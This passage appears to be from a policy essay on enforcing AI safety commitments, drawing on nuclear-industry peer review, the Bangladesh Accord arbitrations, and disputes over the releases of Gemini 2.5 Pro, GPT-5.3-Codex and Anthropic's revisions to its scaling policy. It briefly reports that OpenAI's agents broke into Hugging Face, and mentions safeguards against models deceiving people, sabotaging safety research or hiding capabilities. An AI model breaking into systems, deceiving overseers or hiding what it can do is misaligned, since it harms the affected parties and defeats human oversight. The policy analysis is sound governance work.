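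The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed all of this with its power to shut a plant down. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The oil-spill commission also described a voluntary programme without such backing, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. Four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

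American nuclear plants performed much better after the 1979 accident. Reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the following year, and by 2010 they had been running more than 90 percent of the time for three years. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC changed its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised INPO for lax inspections at some plants and asked whether industry funding compromises its impartiality.

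### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation shows how slowly peer pressure can work. The oil-spill commission credits INPO with helping bring about a shutdown and the departure of several top executives at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave the dates of the confrontation in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

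| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects again, earlier than usual, and gives the plant a 5, the worst grade |
| January to May 1986 | Pate writes to the chief executive and meets him privately, and a small team checks progress |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
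| March 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown after reports that operators slept on duty |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan is unlikely to bring lasting change |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate asks the company to send his findings to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials |

The plant ran for about 15 months after it received the worst grade. The immediate cause of the shutdown was a report to the NRC from General Electric engineers working there under contract, who had already told the company's managers about the operators' behaviour without success. In later interviews, someone alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. INPO had raised the plant's grade only five months before the shutdown, so its inspectors evidently missed how bad things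 were.

The NRC had fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for repeated operator errors, but this was a trivial sum for a large utility and also failed to fix the problem. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's evaluation reports on the plant since 1984, but that access was evidently not enough either.

INPO had more effect after the shutdown, because the company then needed the regulator's permission to restart. The chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of industry experts, which criticised the company's plan for blaming the operators and sparing senior management. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the executives that September. The company later revised its plan to include two of Pate's three recommendations, according to a record the NRC released in 2020. One of them called for the company to make major changes in its culture and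 hold managers accountable.

The compliance inequality applies to managers as well as companies. Philadelphia Electric's executives paid none of a $200,000 fine themselves, but losing their jobs hurt them a great deal. An AI compact could give executives the same incentive by addressing its findings to a company's board and naming the executive responsible for each promise.

### What AI companies would lack

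In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role by using companies' expertise, but they address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. INPO's history supports dividing the work between industry and regulators, since industry peers diagnosed the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant and the NRC, the regulator, shut it down.

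Competition is the largest difference between the two industries. In INPO's early years most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a company gained few customers when another's plant closed. Utilities could therefore share safety lessons and lend staff with little to lose. An AI company that helps a rival fix its safety problems may help it release a better model sooner. Competition also makes G much larger in AI.

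The oil-spill commission noted that nuclear plants were also easier to oversee than oil rigs because there were few of them, at fixed sites, with a small number of known designs. AI models change much faster than either, so a company could release several generations between two INPO-style inspections.

Confidential grades could still work among AI companies. A chief executive would probably dislike having to explain a poor grade to four rivals, whose engineers could judge the explanation. But peer pressure alone is a weak basis for enforcement. The oil-spill commission thought peer pressure had mattered more than formal sanctions in Responsible Care, yet the emissions studies found no sign that the programme had reduced its members' average pollution.

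It is not yet clear whether newcomers to the industry will join INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce government inspections. If the NRC reduces its oversight too much, INPO could lose some of the backing that made companies listen to it.

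### Bonds

A bond is money that a company hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. It makes F large, and no one has to collect the money from a company that has just decided to defy its peers. An independent trustee would hold the money and release it only after a ruling.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents taking on paid work post a bond of computing time, which they would forfeit if they violated a contract. A third party would also hold their pay in escrow until someone had verified the work. The proposal leaves the detailed design for later, but both ideas could apply to companies. Losing computing time would slow a company down, much as the punishment does in the model by Han and colleagues. A cloud provider would have to hold the deposit, since a company could refuse to give up chips in its own data centres.

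Escrow reduces G, the gain from a breach. Suppose members had to place half of the early profit from a new model in escrow until the test results were in, and lost it if they had skipped the tests. In the earlier example, G would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. At δ = 0.8 and a 50 percent chance of detection, the bond needed would fall from $2.8 billion to $0.8 billion. But a company determined to cheat might also stop paying into escrow, so the bond has to be in place first.

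A bond also has to be small enough that honest companies will join. If a $2.8 billion bond earns 3 percentage points a year less than the company could earn elsewhere, it costs $84 million a year. A 5 percent chance each year that a judge wrongly finds a breach and takes the whole bond adds an expected $140 million. The total of $224 million is still below the $300 million that membership is worth. At a 10 percent error rate, the total would be $364 million, and an honest company would stay out. Large penalties therefore depend partly on accurate rulings.

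The compact should not pay forfeited money to the other members, because that would give them a motive to invent breaches as well as a stronger motive to look for them. Paying it to independent safety research or to people harmed by the breach would avoid this problem.

### Insurance

Insurers can make unsafe conduct expensive before anything goes wrong. LawAI describes how they act as private regulators. Once an insurer sells a policy, it profits from every accident it prevents, so it has reason to monitor its customers and encourage precautions. An insurer could charge a company more for missing a test, without proving that the company broke a promise.

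Insurers could also improve the tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to UL, a product-testing organisation that earned its authority while answering to insurers, who paid when it made mistakes. An evaluator who answered to an insurer would have a similar reason to be accurate. But as the article notes, much of the risk falls on outsiders, and companies will buy little insurance for harm to others unless they expect to be liable for it.

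American nuclear operators share part of this liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires all of them to contribute after a major accident at any one plant. Reddy argues that this gives each operator a strong reason to monitor the others. If five AI companies agreed to share the cost of an accident equally, and one of them caused $10 billion of harm to outsiders, each would pay $2 billion. Each would therefore have that much at stake in its rivals' conduct, but the company at fault would pay only a fifth of the cost. It would be better to charge that company half, or $5 billion, and the other four $1.25 billion each.

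Insurance works less well for the worst accidents. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base premiums on.

### A penalty ladder for AI

A threat deters a company only if the company believes that someone will carry it out, which depends partly on what the enforcer would lose by doing so. The table applies this reasoning to six graduated sanctions that an AI compact could use.

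| Penalty | Who would impose it | Cost to them | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The compact's office | Some staff time | Yes |
| Remedial plan with a deadline | The office, advised by engineers from other members | More staff time, and friction with the company | Yes, if missing the deadline leads automatically to publication |
| Publication of the breach | The office | A possible lawsuit, and bad press for the whole industry | Yes, if the rules fix the date in advance |
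| Forfeited bond | The trustee, after an independent ruling | Legal costs | Yes, if the trustee already holds the bond |
| Suspension | An independent panel | Lost fees, and less access to the company's models | Partly |
| Expulsion | An independent panel or a vote of the members | Lost fees, no further oversight, and a rival free of the rules | Hardly, against a leading company |

Members should have little say over the first four penalties. A company that votes to punish a rival today may need that rival's leniency next year, so members have a reason to excuse one another. The rules could make each penalty take effect on a fixed date unless an independent panel stops it.

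The deadlines also have to suit the speed of AI development. Pate turned to the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator 37 months after INPO had found clear evidence of decline. In an AI compact, a company that delivered a test report late might get a private notice the next day and have a week to submit a plan. The office could publish the breach after 30 days, and the trustee could take 1 percent of the bond after 45. A company that released a model without testing it at all should face forfeiture of the full bond without going through the early steps, because it may have earned most of its gain before a slower process ended.

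Because some membership benefits also protect the public, a suspended company should still receive warnings about dangerous failures at other companies, and should still have to report its own. It could lose its vote, its right to advertise its membership and any discount on insurance.

Expulsion can even leave the company better off. In the earlier example of five equal companies, a company loses 10 when all five test, but only 6 if the others expel it and it stops testing. Expulsion therefore hurts the company only if membership was worth more than 4 to it. An AI compact would need outside businesses to make membership that valuable, as NEIL did for INPO.

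A company that expects a severe penalty may also leave before it is imposed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a contract is least binding in the cases that matter most, because a company ordered to stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The trustee should therefore keep a departing member's bond until its remaining duties under the compact have ended. A company that values its next model at more than the bond could still leave, but it would at least have to pay to do so.

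## Disputes: who decides whether a promise was broken

A trustee can't forfeit a company's bond until someone rules that the company broke the compact. If the compact doesn't name a judge, the company will read the rules in its own favor, its critics will read them differently, and neither has to give in. Both may be sincere, because most promises can be read in more than one way.

Suppose a compact requires an outside test of every "new model" before release, and a member company releases an untested model that it calls an update of an old one. People may disagree about the facts, such as how much further training the company did. They may agree on the facts but disagree about what the rule means, such as whether a heavily retrained model is "new". Or they may agree that the company broke the rule but disagree about the remedy, such as whether it should withdraw the model or just test it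 late.

Engineers can settle a dispute about facts if they can see the training records. More evidence won't settle a dispute about what a promise means, so someone needs the authority to choose one interpretation for everybody. The remedy depends heavily on timing, because a company can delay a model before release but can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

### The Bangladesh Accord

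On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had checked two of the building's factories against a voluntary industry standard shortly before the disaster.

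Three weeks later, clothing brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract usually called the Bangladesh Accord. The unions included two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 40 brands signed at first and 220 had signed by July 2015.

A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for brands and unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. It hired a chief inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to finish a report within two weeks of each inspection and publish it within six, along with the factory's repair plan. Brands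 paid for the programme in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018), in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord*, report an annual budget of $11 million and 94 engineers.

The factories had not signed the contract, so the brands had to make them comply. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier refused, the brand had to send a notice, then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. Almost 10 percent of the factories received notices or warnings, according to Croucher and colleagues, and by September 2016 the programme had cut off 41 of them. The brands also had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable. Without this duty, a brand could have demanded repairs while paying its suppliers too little to make them.

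If a brand failed to meet its own duties, a union could file a charge with the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration, in which private judges make a ruling that ordinary courts will enforce. The contract specified that the courts of the brand's home country, where it was likely to have assets, would enforce the ruling.

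### Two cases in The Hague

IndustriALL and UNI took one brand to arbitration in July 2016 and another in October. They said the brands had neither made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor agreed to prices that would cover the work. Both brands denied it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered the cases.

The steering committee had already investigated both charges. In one case, its investigators agreed that the brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. Even so, the three union representatives concluded that the charge had merit and the three brand representatives concluded that it did not, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

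The contract allowed an appeal from the committee's "decision", and the brands argued that a deadlocked committee had not made one. If they had been right, the brand representatives could have kept any case out of arbitration by voting together. The arbitrators rejected the argument on 4 September 2017, reasoning that the contract did not say what form a decision had to take and that its 21-day limit suggested the drafters didn't expect a long written judgment. The ruling established that the unions could bring a claim, nearly 14 months after the first one.

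The arbitration clause had other gaps. It cited a model law, a template for countries drafting their own arbitration statutes, so it did not settle who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties couldn't agree. It also did not specify where the arbitration would take place or which country's law applied. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes how the parties filled most of these gaps by agreement. Roger Alford had predicted on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2013) that they would "muddle through", but doing so depended on the brands' cooperation. The brands accepted a set of rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only", and a more stubborn brand could have fought over each gap. The 2018 version of the contract specified Dutch law, The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

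The unions asked the arbitrators to declare a breach, order the brands to set aside money for repairs and award workers extra pay for dangerous work. Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled. According to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm, the first settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their second round of arguments. The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers.

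The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The case may also have sped up repairs. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the unions filed the claim. A year later, one had gone from about 50 percent complete to more than 90, but many others were still near 50. IndustriALL was a party to the case, and its report doesn't show how fast these factories would have improved without it.

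Both brands had met the terms of their settlements by June 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). But because they settled before the main hearing, the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the contract, or on how much a brand had to pay to make repairs "financially feasible". The other brands learned that unions were willing to sue, but they still didn't know what the rule required of them.

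The two brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret because they feared irreparable damage to their reputations, while the unions wanted to publish almost everything. The arbitrators published the progress of the cases and redacted versions of their orders, but withheld the brands' names, and the public never learned them. The brands could stay anonymous because more than 200 had signed. In a compact of five AI companies, a description of the model would probably identify its developer.

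### Comparison with the Alliance

Gap and Walmart led a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which began in July 2013 and had 29 members, almost all North American. It also inspected factories, published reports and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But unions had only an advisory role, and members' only legally binding duty was to pay their fees. No worker or union could take an Alliance brand to arbitration.

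The results don't clearly favour the Bangladesh Accord, the programme with the judge. The Alliance's final report, in December 2018, listed 93 percent of the faults found as repaired, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The Accord had been much slower at first, and its *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) listed more than 1,000 factories as behind schedule. By April 2018 it had reached 84 percent, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018).

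Croucher and colleagues argue that legal enforceability was the crucial component of the Bangladesh Accord's success, but the Alliance's 93 percent counts somewhat against that view. The two figures are hard to compare, because the Alliance had eight more months and dropping 178 factories for slow progress may have raised its average. Critics have also questioned the Alliance's reporting, but the main critic, the Clean Clothes Campaign, had helped create the rival Accord.

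The Alliance is also a poor guide to what a voluntary programme would achieve alone. The two programmes shared technical standards and accepted each other's inspections of factories that supplied both. Donaghey and Reinecke found that the Alliance tightened its rules in response to the Bangladesh Accord's stricter ones, for example by protecting workers who refused to enter a dangerous building from reprisals. Under either programme, a factory that ignored an inspector could lose its customers, so factories had a strong reason to make repairs whether or not anybody could sue the brands. Arbitration had its clearest effect on the brands, two of which paid for repairs after unions brought arbitration cases against them in The Hague.

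The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Brands and unions have renewed the Bangladesh Accord three times, and 300 brands had signed its successor by September 2026. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and records verified repairs for 81 percent of 156,325 safety findings. This rate doesn't show a decline since 2018, because the council has changed its method and the total includes 60,413 hazards found after the first inspections. In 2017 the two programmes covered only about 63 percent of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories (NYU Stern, 2017).

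### What made the brands sign

Unions and campaigners had drafted a similar agreement before Rana Plaza, but it needed at least four companies to take effect and fewer than four joined. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's history of the negotiations, Gap contributed to the text but announced its own programme in October 2012.

The disaster changed the brands' incentives. Reinecke and Donaghey (2015), in *After Rana Plaza*, attribute the agreement to two kinds of pressure. Global unions could negotiate and sign a contract on workers' behalf, and campaign groups could threaten sales by telling shoppers which brands had bought from Rana Plaza. In the United States and Canada, students pressed universities to require licensed makers of university clothing to join the agreement.

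No party has comparable leverage over frontier AI companies today. A business that has built its software around one company's model can't switch as easily as an angry shopper can switch clothing brands. Most people whom an AI accident could hurt don't know it, and no organisation can sign a contract for all of them. Reinecke and Donaghey note that workers have more power when employers can't easily replace them. Leading AI researchers are very hard to replace, which is an advantage that garment workers lacked. But no union represents them across the industry, and those who own shares in their employer gain when it moves fast.

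Large customers, insurers or governments could take the unions' place as parties to an AI compact, but the compact would have to give them an explicit right to bring cases. In 2007 a labour group sued Walmart in California on behalf of workers, alleging breaches of the company's code of conduct for suppliers. Donaghey and Reinecke report that the workers had no standing to sue, because Walmart had written the code to protect its own reputation.

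### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025, without a safety report. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental". A short report followed on 16 April, along with a "preview" version of essentially the same model. On 28 April, Google added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* sets out these dates. A longer report appeared in late June.

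On 29 August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 British parliamentarians, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever Google calls it. They also pointed out that Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in its risk assessments, but had refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

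Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 (Fortune, 2025). But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Its statement was therefore accurate, but it did not show that the British government had tested the model before release.

PauseAI is probably right about the word "deployed". It is harder to show that Google broke the promise to assess risks before deployment, because Google said it had run its own tests, and the Seoul text calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI alleges a breach only of the "spirit" of that promise. Its complaint about explaining the role of governments is stronger, since Google took five months to confirm the institute's involvement, though the text sets no deadline for the explanation. Reasonable judges could disagree about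 whether Google broke its promises, and no judge had the authority to decide.

The parliamentarians mainly asked for clearer rules, including a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports and the names of the testers for each model. Like Google, OpenAI relied on a definition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it argued, the model was "not a frontier model".

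### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework (Fortune, 2026). The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but treated it as high-risk as a precaution. Its safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

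OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The group also alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, which OpenAI denied.

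According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The two sides mainly disagreed about what the rule meant. If a high cybersecurity rating is enough to trigger the safeguards, OpenAI needed them in place before release. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the question is whether it did, and outsiders would need OpenAI's test results to judge that. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous, chose the reading that allowed the release and published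 that reading with the model. No independent ruling on the allegation appears to have been published.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project describes a pattern of companies not keeping these commitments when they conflict with a release. Its examples are cases the group itself considers breaches, so they can't show how often companies delay a model to keep a promise.

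A similar dispute followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework also has a higher "critical" level, at which OpenAI must add safeguards before it continues development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the criteria for that level, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI had deployed the model only internally, so outsiders had even less evidence than they had for GPT-5.3-Codex.

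### A procedure for an AI compact

An AI compact needs a faster process than the one in The Hague. Google released the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro only 22 days after the experimental version. The Bangladesh Accord gave its steering committee 21 days to decide a charge, and an AI panel could have the same limit.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Someone files a complaint with the compact's office |
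| 2 | The office checks that the complaint cites a rule and some evidence, and orders the company to preserve its records and a copy of the model |
| 3 | The office draws a panel of three by lot, and the panel considers interim measures |
| 8 | The company answers and hands over its evidence |
| 14 | The panel holds a hearing |
| 21 | The panel publishes its decision |
| 28 | The time limit for an appeal expires |
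| 49 | An appeal panel publishes the final decision |

Other members, evaluators, the companies' own staff and affected governments should all be able to complain. A few public-interest groups named in the compact should be able to as well, because members may prefer not to accuse one another. A complaint alone shouldn't delay a release, or companies would file complaints to slow down their rivals. Anyone who files a complaint in bad faith should pay the costs.

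Outsiders usually can't prove a breach from public documents, so a complainant should only have to show reasonable grounds to suspect one. The company would then have to produce the relevant test results and records. The panel would see everything, and so would one expert acting for the complainant, after agreeing to keep the material confidential. If the company withholds something, the panel could assume that it would have helped the complainant.

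In the Bangladesh cases, each side chose one arbitrator, and nearly seven months passed between the first claim and the formation of the full tribunal. An AI compact could instead have an outside body appoint a pool of twelve people in advance, with fixed terms and no recent ties to any member. Suppose four of the twelve lean towards the companies. If the office draws all three panelists by lot, the chance that at least two of them lean that way is about 24 percent. If the company picks one of the four, the complainant picks one of the other eight and the office draws only the third panelist, the chance is 30 percent. Drawing all three by lot would also mean the parties have no appointments to negotiate. A panel of three can't tie, and the rules should state that the complaint goes forward even if a member resigns or refuses to take part.

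Interim measures matter most when a company is about to do something it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The panel could order a short delay if the complaint looks strong and the possible harm would be hard to reverse. If the company has already released the model to customers, the panel could stop it from adding more customers or require closer monitoring until it rules. Some factual disputes will need new tests that take longer than 21 days. The panel could then extend the deadline once, by two weeks, and keep the interim measures in place.

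An appeal should go to five other members of the pool. They should decide questions of meaning from scratch but accept the first panel's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. The compact has to specify this, because the parties in The Hague disagreed about what an "appeal" involved. The first decision should stay in force until the appeal is decided, so that a company can't gain four more weeks just by filing one.

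The published decision should name the company, state the facts and explain how the panel interpreted the rule. That interpretation should bind every member. If the parties settle, the panel should still be able to rule on what the disputed words mean, so that other companies know what the rule requires.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, and the panel could treat a company's own safety framework the same way. Companies might respond by promising less, so the compact would also need to set minimum contents for these frameworks. A company that finds its own wording ambiguous, as OpenAI did, could ask the panel for a ruling before it releases a model.

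## Amendment: who can change or withdraw a promise

A company that expects to lose a dispute over its own safety framework can rewrite the framework first. In the volunteer test example, a company whose model scores 30 percent, above the company's limit of 20, could raise the limit to 35 and release the model the next day. It would have broken no promise, so a panel would have nothing to rule on.

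In the IAD framework, the limit is a scope rule, and the duty to add safeguards above it is a choice rule. The amendment clause is an aggregation rule, because it determines whose agreement a change needs. On the canal, changing the rota takes a two-thirds vote, so a household that wants water tonight can't rewrite the rules on its own to get it. A frontier AI company can usually amend its safety framework without anyone else's agreement.

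A company that can freely amend its promise can also avoid the penalty for breaking it. It can comply, breach or amend, and a company that cares only about money will choose the cheapest option. If complying costs $2 billion, breaching forfeits a $2.8 billion bond and amending causes bad press that costs $100 million, the company will amend. It would still amend if the bond were $10 billion.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

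The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

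The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision. The table shows those that matter most here.

| Version | In force from | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and criminals are more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal it |
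| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause whatever rivals do, and adds public safety goals and regular risk reports | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons | The new wording fits the danger better |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI that automates AI research | The earlier wording left open what would count as crossing it |

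Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Some revisions plainly reflect learning. The first version called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power, but Anthropic found that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. A company bound by that rule would have had to make up a number or stop work for no good reason.

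Other revisions are harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had improved the tests. Three days probably made no difference to safety, but the company responded to the missed deadline by doubling the limit to six months. Version 2.2 of its policy relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the standard first took effect in May 2025. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but the change didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

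Under the current amendment clause in Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

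The trust has more power over one kind of exception than over the rules themselves. It must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals already pose similar risks, but Anthropic only has to consult the trust to rewrite the whole policy.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the February change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor reported that one Anthropic executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wanted to avoid tying the company "to the mast".

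The earlier example of five equal companies supports part of this argument. If nobody tests, each company loses 30. A company that tests alone loses 10 from the delay and 24 from its share of the harm the others cause, so it ends up 4 worse off. But the total harm falls from 150 to 120. Testing alone makes the world less safe only if it raises the harm from the other four companies by more than a quarter, perhaps because they take over its customers and researchers.

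Nobody has good evidence on whether the effect would be that large. In Gan's race model, a lone slowdown can still help, but the model's inputs are assumptions. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the careful company is far ahead of its rivals in safety research and would quickly lose its influence if it slowed down alone.

### The case against

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a commitment matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause without one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

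Anthropic could reply that it had always called the policy a living document. That gave readers fair warning of revisions, but hardly of this one. In version 3.0 the company itself described the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". (A footnote in the versions from October 2024 onwards did allow lower safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.)

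The timing also supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automated AI research, though it judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. The commitment was therefore close to having practical consequences when Anthropic replaced it. The company also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the commitment and added a narrow exception for that situation.

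On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so not all of them can have wanted Anthropic to pause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider, acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

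The same month, Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei admitted "many mistakes" but wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposed legal speed limits for the industry instead. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise has the same weakness as the old one, because only Anthropic can say what it believes.

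### A threshold met after the change

The new policy soon faced a test when Anthropic told investors, on 10 November 2026, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) reports this in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, citing an amended share prospectus. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic relied on the second condition and based its finding on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

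Under version 2.2, Anthropic had a similar threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, and committed not to train or deploy such models without the required safeguards. Whether it would have had to stop depends on how its safeguards compared with the old standard. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out its own plan, which includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and an outside review of its risk reports. Version 3.4 also recommends that every developer show that even a state-backed attacker or a malicious employee is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with its models, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

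The history of the threshold doesn't fit a purely cynical account, though. Anthropic narrowed the definition on 8 July. Under the new wording, steady or slowing AI progress doesn't count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI's help. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week later. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A company that mainly wanted to avoid the threshold could have kept narrowing it. Anthropic instead declared four months later that it had met the threshold, although by then meeting it no longer required a pause.

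Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that a company may hold back without a binding promise. But a pause in general release is narrower than a pause in development, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also choose to resume. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

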